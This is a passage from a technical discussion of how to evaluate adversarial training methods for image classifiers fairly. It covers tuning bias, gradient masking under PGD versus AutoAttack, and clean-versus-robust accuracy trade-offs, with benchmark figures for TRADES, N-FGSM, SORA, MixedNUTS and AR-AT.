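Tuning adds bias as well as noise. If a researcher tries ten equally good settings and keeps the one with the best test result, and the standard deviation is 0.4 points, that result will be about 0.6 points too high on average. The usual baseline, TRADES at $\beta = 6$, does not get this boost. Held-out validation images reduce the problem, but the attack used for selection still matters. Pan and Yao selected checkpoints by accuracy under PGD-10, which can favour a network that masks gradients. One method they tested, SSAT, had 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack.

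Searching for settings also takes compute. N-FGSM trains about 3.6 times as fast as multi-step training on CIFAR-10, so trying four settings uses up the saving. *SORA* avoids this search by testing each fast method with one configuration on every dataset. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM reached 15.52% accuracy under AutoAttack and 49.38% on clean images, while SORA reached 18.56% and 57.26%. This kind of test measures how well settings transfer, which is useful to someone with a new dataset and little compute, but it does not measure the best result each method can reach.

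### Comparing models with unequal clean accuracy

Two methods are hard to compare from a single pair of clean and robust accuracies each when one is more robust and the other more accurate on clean data. Varying $\beta$ in TRADES produces a curve of such pairs, and as $\beta$ grows, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. A new method that gains one point of robust accuracy and loses three points of clean accuracy may therefore do no better than TRADES with a larger $\beta$. An improvement is convincing when a method beats another on both measures or lies clearly above the curve for a tuned baseline.

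Combining existing networks can also raise clean accuracy, without a new loss. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on the leaderboard, combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one without further training. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. Mixing therefore gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On the same dataset, AR-AT gains 14.9 clean points over TRADES and loses 2.7 robust points, with a much smaller network. AR-AT also avoids running a second large network on every image, as the mixture must. A feature loss whose main benefit is clean accuracy should still be compared with mixing, as well as with TRADES at a lower $\beta$.
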